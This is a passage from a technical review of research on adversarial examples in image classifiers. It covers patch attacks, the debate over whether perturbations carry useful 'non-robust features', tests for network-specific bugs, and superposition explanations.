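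On ImageNet, the evidence is more favourable to adversarial training. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) pasted ten patches designed to fool three ordinary networks onto 5,000 photographs. Each patch was 50 pixels wide and covered about 5% of a picture. The table gives the range of results for other networks.

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a patch | Given the patch's target label |
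|---|---|---|---|
| Three with ordinary training | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% |
| Three with adversarial training | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Three with far more training images | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 0.8–10.4% |

The adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy and the ordinary ones lost 20 to 28, although Pintor and colleagues describe these losses as similar. The adversarially trained networks started from a lower accuracy, so the two groups ended with similar accuracy. The best of the networks trained on more images lost only 6 points without any adversarial training.

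The adversarially trained networks rarely predicted the target label, but this is harder to interpret because the patches were made using ordinary networks and may have transferred badly. Patches made directly against the adversarially trained networks could lower accuracy further, so these accuracies are also upper bounds.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, slightly transformed an FGSM perturbation before adding it to the image, and fooled models that had seemed robust to AutoAttack. If the transformation only moves the pattern, every pixel still changes by at most ε, so AutoAttack overestimated the models' robustness within that limit. If it makes some pixels change by more than ε, the models failed on perturbations larger than those AutoAttack tested.

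Accuracy is lower still when many attacks are tested together. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports worst-case accuracy below random guessing in a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) knew of no defence that worked against both small pixel changes and patches, so they treated the two separately. They also redesigned traffic signs with symbols and colours that are harder to confuse. Combined with adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy by up to 25 points over earlier methods.

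The patch and sticker tests by Wu, Pintor and their colleagues used image files, not photographs of printed attacks. A real attack could be weaker than their results suggest, because printing changes its colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* found that pixel values varied considerably over short periods even in controlled conditions. But a robust network might also lose accuracy in poor light or at an odd angle, and its score on clean files would not reflect that. To measure the benefit of adversarial training in front of a camera, researchers would have to print attacks made separately for a robust and an ordinary network, then photograph both sets, and clean prints, under the same conditions.

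## A training set relabelled by perturbations

A successful attack shows that a network responds to the perturbation, but not why it does. The perturbation may exploit an accident of training unrelated to the classes, or it may contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility by training new networks on perturbed images that all looked mislabelled to a person. The new networks still classified many ordinary images correctly.

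### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It might measure how furry an object looks, or something no person would notice. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is ρ-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

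for some ρ above zero. The feature then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if, for some γ above zero, this still holds when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even for γ = 0. It helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

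A toy problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why a classifier would rely on such features. Each example has one strong signal, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak signals, which are random numbers with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. With 10,000 weak signals, that mean can be as small as 0.03. Each weak signal then has the right sign only 51% of the time, but averaging them all shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

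Suppose an attacker can change every signal by up to 0.06. The strong signal falls from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign. The mean of each weak signal moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average almost always has the wrong sign.

| Feature | Right sign | Usefulness | Right sign under attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.84 |
| Average of 10,000 weak signals | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.1% | −0.95 |

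Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours classifiers that use the average. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this problem, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

### From dog to "cat"

Real images don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an attack to separate the two kinds:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on correctly labelled images.
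2. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as cat.
3. They ran a 100-step PGD attack to make the network label the image a cat.
4. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
5. They did this for the whole training set, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

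The perturbations were small. On CIFAR-10, each perturbed image had to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 2.3 grey levels out of 255.

The researchers chose the target class in two ways. For the random set, they drew it separately for each image. For the fixed set, they used the class that followed the image's original class on the list, so all images of one class received the same wrong label.

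They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

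Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs. If the categories have equal numbers of test photographs, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training on the relabelled sets would not have favoured that answer, since "dog" was not the most common label in either. Still, the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

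Other researchers have reproduced the effect. The journal Distill invited comments on the paper, and two commentators who were sceptical at first, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, repeated the experiment with their own code, as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also reproduced both versions on CIFAR-10.

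### Why fixed relabelling is the harder test

When the new labels are chosen at random, an image's visible content doesn't help predict its new label. A picture labelled "cat" might show a dog, a ship or a frog. Anything the new network learns that generalizes must therefore come from the perturbations.

With fixed relabelling, visible content predicts the new label perfectly. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network can fit the data by learning that dog-shaped things are cats, but it would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong. To do well on the test, a network has to learn from the perturbations, even though the visible content gives it a large, clear and misleading signal.

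Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the new network relied on each signal by comparing its predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images with two sets of labels. Its predictions matched the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which it had learned to associate with the visible content, 16.2% of the time. So it had relied more on the perturbation than on anything a person could see.

As a control, they made a second fixed set by attacking an adversarially trained network. The attack usually fails to change such a network's answer, so it should add little that predicts the target class. A network trained on this set agreed with the true labels only 5.8% of the time and with the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations and wrong labels are therefore not enough to produce the effect, which depends on which network is attacked.

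Networks trained this way do not always rely more on the perturbations than on the visible content. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed version on CIFAR-10 with fewer attack steps and different budgets. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, the new network matched the true labels 33.2% of the time and the shifted ones 27.3%. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, it matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted ones 40.4%. Both figures for the true labels are far above what a network would score if it had learned only from visible content, so the network learned something from the perturbations in both cases, but in the second it relied mostly on visible content.

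*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports a similar spread. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit, random relabelling gave 77.1% accuracy and fixed relabelling gave 42.8%. On MNIST with a limit on each pixel value, random relabelling gave 89.1%, but fixed relabelling gave 10.3%, about the same as guessing.

### From accuracy back to the perturbation

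The new network recognizes cats in ordinary, unperturbed pictures, so the patterns it learned to associate with the label "cat" must also occur in those pictures, and more often than in pictures of other things. In the fixed set, the visible content of the images labelled "cat" came from another class, so it could not have supplied this association. The association must have come from the perturbations, which means the attack on the first network added patterns that are real evidence for "cat" in natural images.

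*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers' reply to comments in Distill, makes the same argument by supposing that the first network had put a large weight on a pattern unrelated to the classes. The attack would add that pattern to every image labelled "cat", and the new network would learn it too. But in ordinary test images the pattern would be as common among dogs as among cats, so the new network would do no better than chance.

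This is also evidence against Tanay and Griffin's proposal that overfitting is the only cause of adversarial examples. A pattern that appeared only by chance in the first network's training images would not help a second network classify new images.

Kumano and colleagues proved for a simple case that perturbations contain information about the classes. They considered a two-class network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to each other. The perturbation is then a weighted sum of the training images, with positive weights for images of the target class and negative weights for the others. The proof requires much smaller perturbations than researchers use in practice. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same three researchers extended the theory to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

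Kumano and colleagues also added the perturbations to random noise, so that the training images had no visible content. Networks trained on these images classified 28% to 33% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. They suggest that noise may be too unlike a photograph for a network to learn anything from it that applies to photographs.

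### Leakage of robust features

The real evidence in a perturbation may come from robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the attack may also strengthen these features very slightly, and that a new network could learn from these small changes.

The researchers' reply gives the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack can shift it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. With random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. Among the images labelled "dog", it averages −0.1 after the attack. The difference is small, but it is in the right direction and nothing counteracts it. With fixed relabelling, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still strongly indicates a dog.

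To measure the leakage, Goh took ten linear features from a classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 and gave a new linear classifier only those features. The new classifier labelled 23.5% of the ordinary test images correctly when trained on the randomly relabelled images, and 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed set.

Leakage therefore explains part of the result for random relabelling. Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the paper's figure for restricted ImageNet. Its figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage is a larger share of the total than his comparison implies. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on leakage, since a deep network could use robust features that a linear model can't. For fixed relabelling, Goh found no leakage and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

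The 43.7% is therefore much better evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower. The same caution applies to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which used only random relabelling. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a network trained on relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% with ordinary training. Some of that 59.24% may come from robust features.

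### Copying the first network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) raised another objection. He argued that the new network learns by copying the first, which had been trained on correct labels, and that this does not require perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, until it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then took the 18,768 training images it had misclassified, left them unaltered, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

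In another demonstration, Wallace took a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

These results show that wrong labels can pass on what a trained network has learned. But in Wallace's experiments the first network assigned the labels, so the labels carry information about it. A horse against a green background may get the label "frog" because the network associates green with frogs, and a new network can pick up the same association. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels for their relabelled sets at random or by a fixed rule before the attack began, so information about the first network could reach the new one only through the perturbation.

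Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the word "copying" but dispute what follows from it. The experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so the network must be copying features rather than weights. Those features would help on new images only if they were already useful.

Wallace's two-dimensional example is harder to answer in this way. He gave 32 random points random labels, so there was no general rule to learn. A small network memorised them, and a second network trained only on the first one's adversarial examples labelled 23 of the 32 original points correctly. The second network had recovered part of the first one's decision boundary without any useful feature. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a few points can determine a simple classifier but not a deep network, whose boundary is far more complex. They also cite images perturbed by Nakkiran's method,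 which fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. If a network could be copied using any images it labels consistently, those images should have worked too.

### A training set without the fragile patterns

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them from the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set to test this. They started with an adversarially trained network and used its last layer before the output, $g$, as a list of the features it relies on. For each training image $x$, they looked for a new image $x_r$ with nearly the same list:

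$$\min_{x_r} \; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

The search started from a different training image, chosen at random, and took 1,000 small steps. The new image kept the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, so they are unrelated to the label.

They then trained an ordinary network on the new images, without adversarial training. As a control, they built another set in the same way from an ordinary network's features. The robust accuracies are for perturbations of limited Euclidean size, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale.

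| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller perturbation budget. The researchers also made a similar set starting from noise, and its 48.27% robust accuracy persisted under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The control shows that the gain did not come from rebuilding the images.

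The vulnerability therefore cannot come from the architecture or the training method alone, because neither changed. Producing a robust network this way still requires adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network is needed to build the set. That network was also much more robust than the one trained on the set.

Removing non-robust features can also reduce accuracy. On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on the original test images. On copies with ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. Non-robust features seem to help mainly when new images come from the same source as the training images and are in the same condition.

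### Learning and transfer go together

If two networks learn the same non-robust features from the data, a perturbation that reverses those features to fool one should also fool the other. This explanation of transfer assumes only that the networks learn similar features, whereas the linear explanation from 2014 assumed that they learn similar weights.

If some architectures are better than others at picking up the features that a ResNet-50 uses, they should learn more from images relabelled with a ResNet-50's perturbations. When trained normally, they should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed relabelled set. The higher an architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images after this training, the more often attacks transferred to its normally trained version. The pattern also appeared when they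 counted only transfers that produced the attacker's chosen label.

The result is what the theory predicts, but it comes from only five architectures, and other explanations of why similar networks make similar mistakes would also fit it. For example, a general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both numbers without non-robust features being the reason.

### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough for proofs. The two classes are clouds of points with the same shape, normally distributed around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how widely the points spread in each direction, the best classifier is

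$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big)$$

The inverse of Σ gives a large weight to directions in which the points hardly vary. Suppose the class means are at 2 and −2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at 0.2 and −0.2 in a second direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions separate the classes equally well, because each mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. But the weights are 2 and 20, so an attacker can change a typical point's label by moving it only 0.4, almost entirely along the second direction. If the classifier used only the first direction, the attacker would have to move the point by 2.

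The second direction is therefore a non-robust feature. It is informative when distance is measured against the spread of the data, but an attacker's budget limits distance in pixel values. In this model, the classifier is vulnerable because these two measures of distance differ.

Adversarial training leaves the learned means unchanged but makes the classifier act as if the data varied more, especially in directions where it varies little. At one attack strength, for example, the derived formula changes the weights from 2 and 20 to about 1.7 and 1.5. The typical distance to the boundary grows from 0.4 to 1.6, while accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.5%.

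The loss of accuracy can be avoided in some problems. The researchers also describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training still finds an accurate but fragile one, because the training objective does not favour the robust classifier.

### Room for other causes

Engstrom and colleagues say they did not mean that adversarial examples are never bugs, though the paper's title suggests it. They accept that some may arise from overfitting, high dimension or other faults unrelated to useful features. They argue that repairing such faults would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still learn the useful features that an attacker can reverse. They also accept that the data may not be the only cause, since some architectures might be unable to learn those features.

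The formal definition is weaker than the experiment. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive power comes entirely from the robust part and its fragility entirely from the useless part. Nakkiran goes further, calling the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it.

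Fixed relabelling does distinguish such mixtures from genuinely useful non-robust features. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and the robust part would still show a dog under the label "cat". A new network trained on these images would learn the wrong association and fail on ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition misses this difference, and Goh considers finding one that captures it an open problem.

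## Perturbations that carry no useful feature

The relabelled training sets show that ordinary attacks often add patterns that help a new network classify real photographs. But a perturbation could also succeed by exploiting an accident in one network's weights, and it would then contain nothing that helps another network tell cats from dogs. Nakkiran made such perturbations on purpose, and later researchers tried to measure how often ordinary attacks produce them.

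### Fooling one network but not its copies

An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is real evidence for "aeroplane", so other networks would respond to it too. To keep such evidence out, Nakkiran trained ten copies of the attacked network, with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. The attack then lowers the sum of two losses:

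$$L(\theta, x', y_{target}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(\theta_i, x', y)$$

The first term falls when the attacked network, with weights $\theta$, gives the altered image $x'$ the target label. The second falls when the copies, with weights $\theta_i$, still give it the true label $y$. Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to use a change that fools the attacked network but not the copies.

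With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the attack produced the target label on the attacked CIFAR-10 network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network that the attack had not used. It gave the target label to 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% of the PGD images. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, the figures were 1.7% and 82.5%.

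Nakkiran also built a training set from these perturbations, shifting the labels by a fixed rule. A network trained on it predicted the true labels of ordinary test images 2.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD perturbations. The first network predicted the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content of the images.

The second term rewards anything that raises the copies' confidence in the true class, so the attack may have added evidence for "dog" to images labelled "aeroplane". That alone would push the new network towards the shifted labels. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford and six colleagues also ran the test with random relabelling, where evidence for the true class can't help to predict the new label. The new network's accuracy on ordinary images was then 11.3%, close to guessing, compared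 with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They pointed out that it fits the link they had found between transfer and learning, since other networks learn nothing from images that don't fool them.

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. In a toy problem, each image was entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A rule based on average brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel, or about 1.3 of 255 grey levels, altered its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data but lost its robustness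 later, as it memorised the wrong labels.

Both demonstrations prove that such weaknesses exist, but they don't measure how common they are in practice, because one used an attack designed to find them and the other used a network that had to memorise about a thousand wrong labels.

### Scoring a perturbation with retrained networks

Crawford and colleagues call a successful perturbation an adversarial bug if it doesn't work by adding or removing features of the data. To recognise one, they train four more networks from different random starting points and average their output probabilities. If the perturbation hardly changes this average, they conclude that it exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone.

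They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. With $\tilde f$ for the averaged output, $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one, the score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

The denominator is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class $y$ and one from the attacker's class $y'$. A score of 1 means that altering a dog image changes the retrained networks' outputs as much as replacing it with a real cat image would on average, while a score near 0 means that the alteration barely changes the outputs.

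Suppose there are only two classes, and the retrained networks typically give a dog picture 95% for "dog" and a cat picture 95% for "cat". A perturbation that lowers their confidence in "dog" from 95% to 90% scores about 0.10. Crawford and colleagues count perturbations that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, so even those under the loosest threshold change the retrained networks' answers only slightly.

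All of this assumes that networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues support this assumption with earlier findings that such networks have very similar decision boundaries. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) adds some indirect support. Across five seeds on MNIST, an image's distance to the boundary varied less from network to network than the distance varied from image to image within one network. But two networks can have boundaries equally far from an image while relying on different features.

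However, a theory of why averaging several networks improves accuracy suggests that a perturbation can change a useful feature and still fail to fool other networks. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies data in which each class has several features, any one of which is enough to identify it. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarises the theory as saying that each network learns only one of two such features per class, depending on its starting weights. A perturbation that reverses a car's wheels could then fool a network that relies on wheels but not one that relies on windows. It would be scored as a bug, although wheels are real evidence of a car. Using four networks reduces this risk. If each learned one of two features at random, none of the four would have the attacked network's feature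 in one case out of 16. With more than two possible features, this would happen more often.

Crawford and colleagues concede that the assumption will fail for some designs and datasets, especially where accuracy varies a lot between training runs. They also expect most perturbations to lie between the two extremes.

### What a small rotation undoes

A second test checks whether a perturbation survives the kinds of changes made to images during training, and it doesn't need the other networks to judge each image. During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the pictures and varied their colours. A network trained this way should learn features that survive such changes, so a perturbation built from those features should survive them too.

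The experiment applied the same random changes to two sets of images, one made with targeted PGD at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the other with Nakkiran's method.

| Images | Target label before the changes | Target label after | True label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The non-transferable perturbations mostly disappeared, and the network recognised the original object again. Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why. Low-scoring images sat in a narrow minimum of the loss for the wrong label, where a small step in almost any direction raised it. High-scoring images sat in a minimum about as wide as an ordinary photograph's.

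The difference is large, but Nakkiran's method has a harder task than PGD because it must fool the attacked network without fooling the retrained ones. The wrong label may therefore have a smaller lead over the other labels, and a small change could erase that lead whatever caused the error. Comparing perturbations with equal leads would show whether the smaller lead explains the difference. The subtle perturbations that failed after printing behaved similarly, but the print experiment did not test whether they would have fooled retrained networks.

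### How the mix changes with the budget

Crawford and colleagues scored successful targeted attacks on two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially at 8/255. In the table, "Bugs" is the share of successful attacks whose perturbations scored below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
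| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the share of bugs similarly fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs need smaller changes than features do, and that gradient attacks switch to features once the budget is large enough.

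The bugs still exist at larger budgets, since any perturbation that works within 1/255 is also permitted within 8/255. But PGD keeps lowering the loss after it has changed the label, so it ends at a different perturbation. A larger perturbation may also fool the retrained networks merely by overshooting the first network's boundary, as the results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest, so the score can't fully separate the effect of a perturbation's content from the effect of its size.

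In the table, bugs make up 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255, compared with 0.2% on the ordinary network. This larger share doesn't mean that adversarial training makes bugs more common, because far fewer attacks succeeded on the adversarially trained network. If the drop from clean accuracy counts the successful attacks, bugs fooled that network on roughly 10% of all test images at 8/255, compared with about 36% for the ordinary network at only 3/255.

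Sharpness-aware minimisation separates the two weaknesses more cleanly. This training method favours weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it lowered the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%, while robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation had to be if the attack could use only the gradients of the retrained networks, which should lead it to shared features. The average change needed per pixel value, on a 0 to 1 scale, was 0.013 for both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training thus seems to remove bugs but leave the fragile features in place.

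### Robustified images that teach fragile features

A network trained ordinarily on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues is much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Bugs looked like a natural explanation, because if the images contain only robust features, whatever still fools the network should be a bug.

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the gap, measuring a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 2.0% for the network trained on robustified images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Their clean accuracies were close (84.5% and 87.8%). The 2.0% is consistent with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported, because the earlier test limited the Euclidean distance to 0.5, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 amounts to a distance of 1.74.

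But bugs were not the explanation. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most also affected other networks trained on the same images. When the researchers rebuilt the images again using the new network's features, the results looked like those made from an ordinary network. Ordinary training had apparently found fragile features in images that were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues infer that a robust feature partly consists of non-robust ones, and that a dataset can't force a network to use the whole feature rather than its parts.

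Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had found the same weakness but interpreted it differently. In one test, a network trained on robustified images had 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They concluded that the vulnerability must come partly from the model, not only from features in the data. The low share of bugs favours Crawford's interpretation, if the score measures what it is meant to.

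### Features that only one kind of training uses

Li and colleagues' main argument is about what counts as a "useful" feature. Ilyas and colleagues had tested non-robust features only by training networks to predict labels, and a meaningless mark would also pass that test if it appeared with the right label often enough. Li and colleagues argue that real features of an object should help with other tasks too.

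They therefore built one training set from an ordinary network's features and one from a robust network's, and used each for four kinds of training. One kind was ordinary training with labels. The others taught a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in hidden parts of a picture, or to remove noise from it. They then put a linear classifier on top of the network to measure how much it had learned about the classes, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy they got with natural images.

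On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels but only 0.074 when it learned by matching altered pictures. Likewise, adversarial examples transferred well between three different network designs trained with labels but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks.

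Li and colleagues go too far in comparing non-robust features to a backdoor, a pattern that someone plants in the training data to trigger a chosen label. A planted pattern doesn't occur in ordinary test photographs, but the features from the relabelled sets helped networks classify such photographs. A pattern can be real evidence for a class even if a network that learns to fill in missing patches never uses it. The experiment is better evidence that training with labels selects these features than that the features are unreal.

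If their account is right, a perturbation that fools every retrained copy of a network should fail on a network trained without labels. Testing only retrained copies can't check this prediction.

### Small parts of visible things

The fragile features may only look meaningless. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of them respond to small details that people also see, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter such a detail with a small change, which looks like noise because it is too small to recognise on its own.

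To test this, they trained a classifier on images relabelled to match their perturbations, which should teach it only non-robust features. They then tested it on robustified images, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier's accuracy would be no better than chance.

With random relabelling, the classifier scored between 21% and 24% on the robustified CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. To rule out the leakage that Goh had described, the researchers also used fixed relabelling, and the scores fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%. These scores are still above chance, whereas a classifier misled by robust features should score below it, but the margin is small. With fixed relabelling on nine ImageNet classes, the scores were 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues compare this with 11.1% for guessing, which assumes classes of equal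 size. However, they took the classes from restricted ImageNet, where more than half of the original categories are dogs.

The later finding about robustified images makes the result harder to interpret. If those images still contain fragile patterns, a classifier that has learned only fragile patterns could score above chance even if those patterns have no link to visible parts. But the fragile patterns may remain because they are parts of the robust ones, as Springer and colleagues suppose.

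Their account also predicts that perturbations made against a slightly robust network should transfer better, because such a network should rely on patterns that more networks share. The results matched this prediction. Targeted perturbations made against an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely gave other designs the chosen label. The success rate rose steeply when the researchers made them against a network trained to withstand a Euclidean change of just 1/16, and fell again with much stronger adversarial training. There would be no reason to expect this if the perturbations only exploited an accident in one network's weights.

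### More features than there is room for

The explanations above place the cause in the data or in an accident of training. A more recent explanation places it in how a network stores what it has learned. A layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its outputs. When it represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and this interference is stronger the more their directions overlap.

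In ordinary pictures, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 unrelated features each rise by 0.1 and each overlaps with "cat" by 0.1, the cat feature rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing about the picture has become more catlike.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the models to store more of them, which made the models easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. The researchers could not control superposition in ResNet-18, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output down into a list of features. They found that PGD raised the average number of active features near the end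 of the network from 126 to 351. The theory predicts this increase, but an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might also need more features to describe any unusual input.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025, worked out which perturbation the theory predicts. In their toy task, each group of inputs provides evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear layer $W_e$ compresses the inputs, and a vector $w_c$ reads out the score of each class $c$. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean size is proportional to

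$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

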